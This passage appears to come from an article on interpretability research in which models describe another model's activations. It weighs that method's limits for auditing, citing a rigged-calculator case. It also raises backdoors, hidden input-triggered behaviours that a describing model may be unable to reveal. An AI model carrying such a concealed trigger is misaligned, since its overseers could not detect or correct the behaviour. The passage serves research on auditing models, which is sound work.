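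That criticism is too harsh for the language-switching case, where the descriptions led researchers to faulty training data. It is stronger when researchers have nothing outside the model to check. In the rigged-calculator case, the auditors needed an attribution graph to confirm that the model had stored its own answer and given it more weight than the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions cannot show which algorithm a model runs or how it combines information across layers.

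They also raise the possibility that some information in activations cannot be put into words. A model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, without being able to describe the trigger. A describing model that started as a copy of it might be unable to describe the trigger either, even if a method that works directly on the activations could find it.
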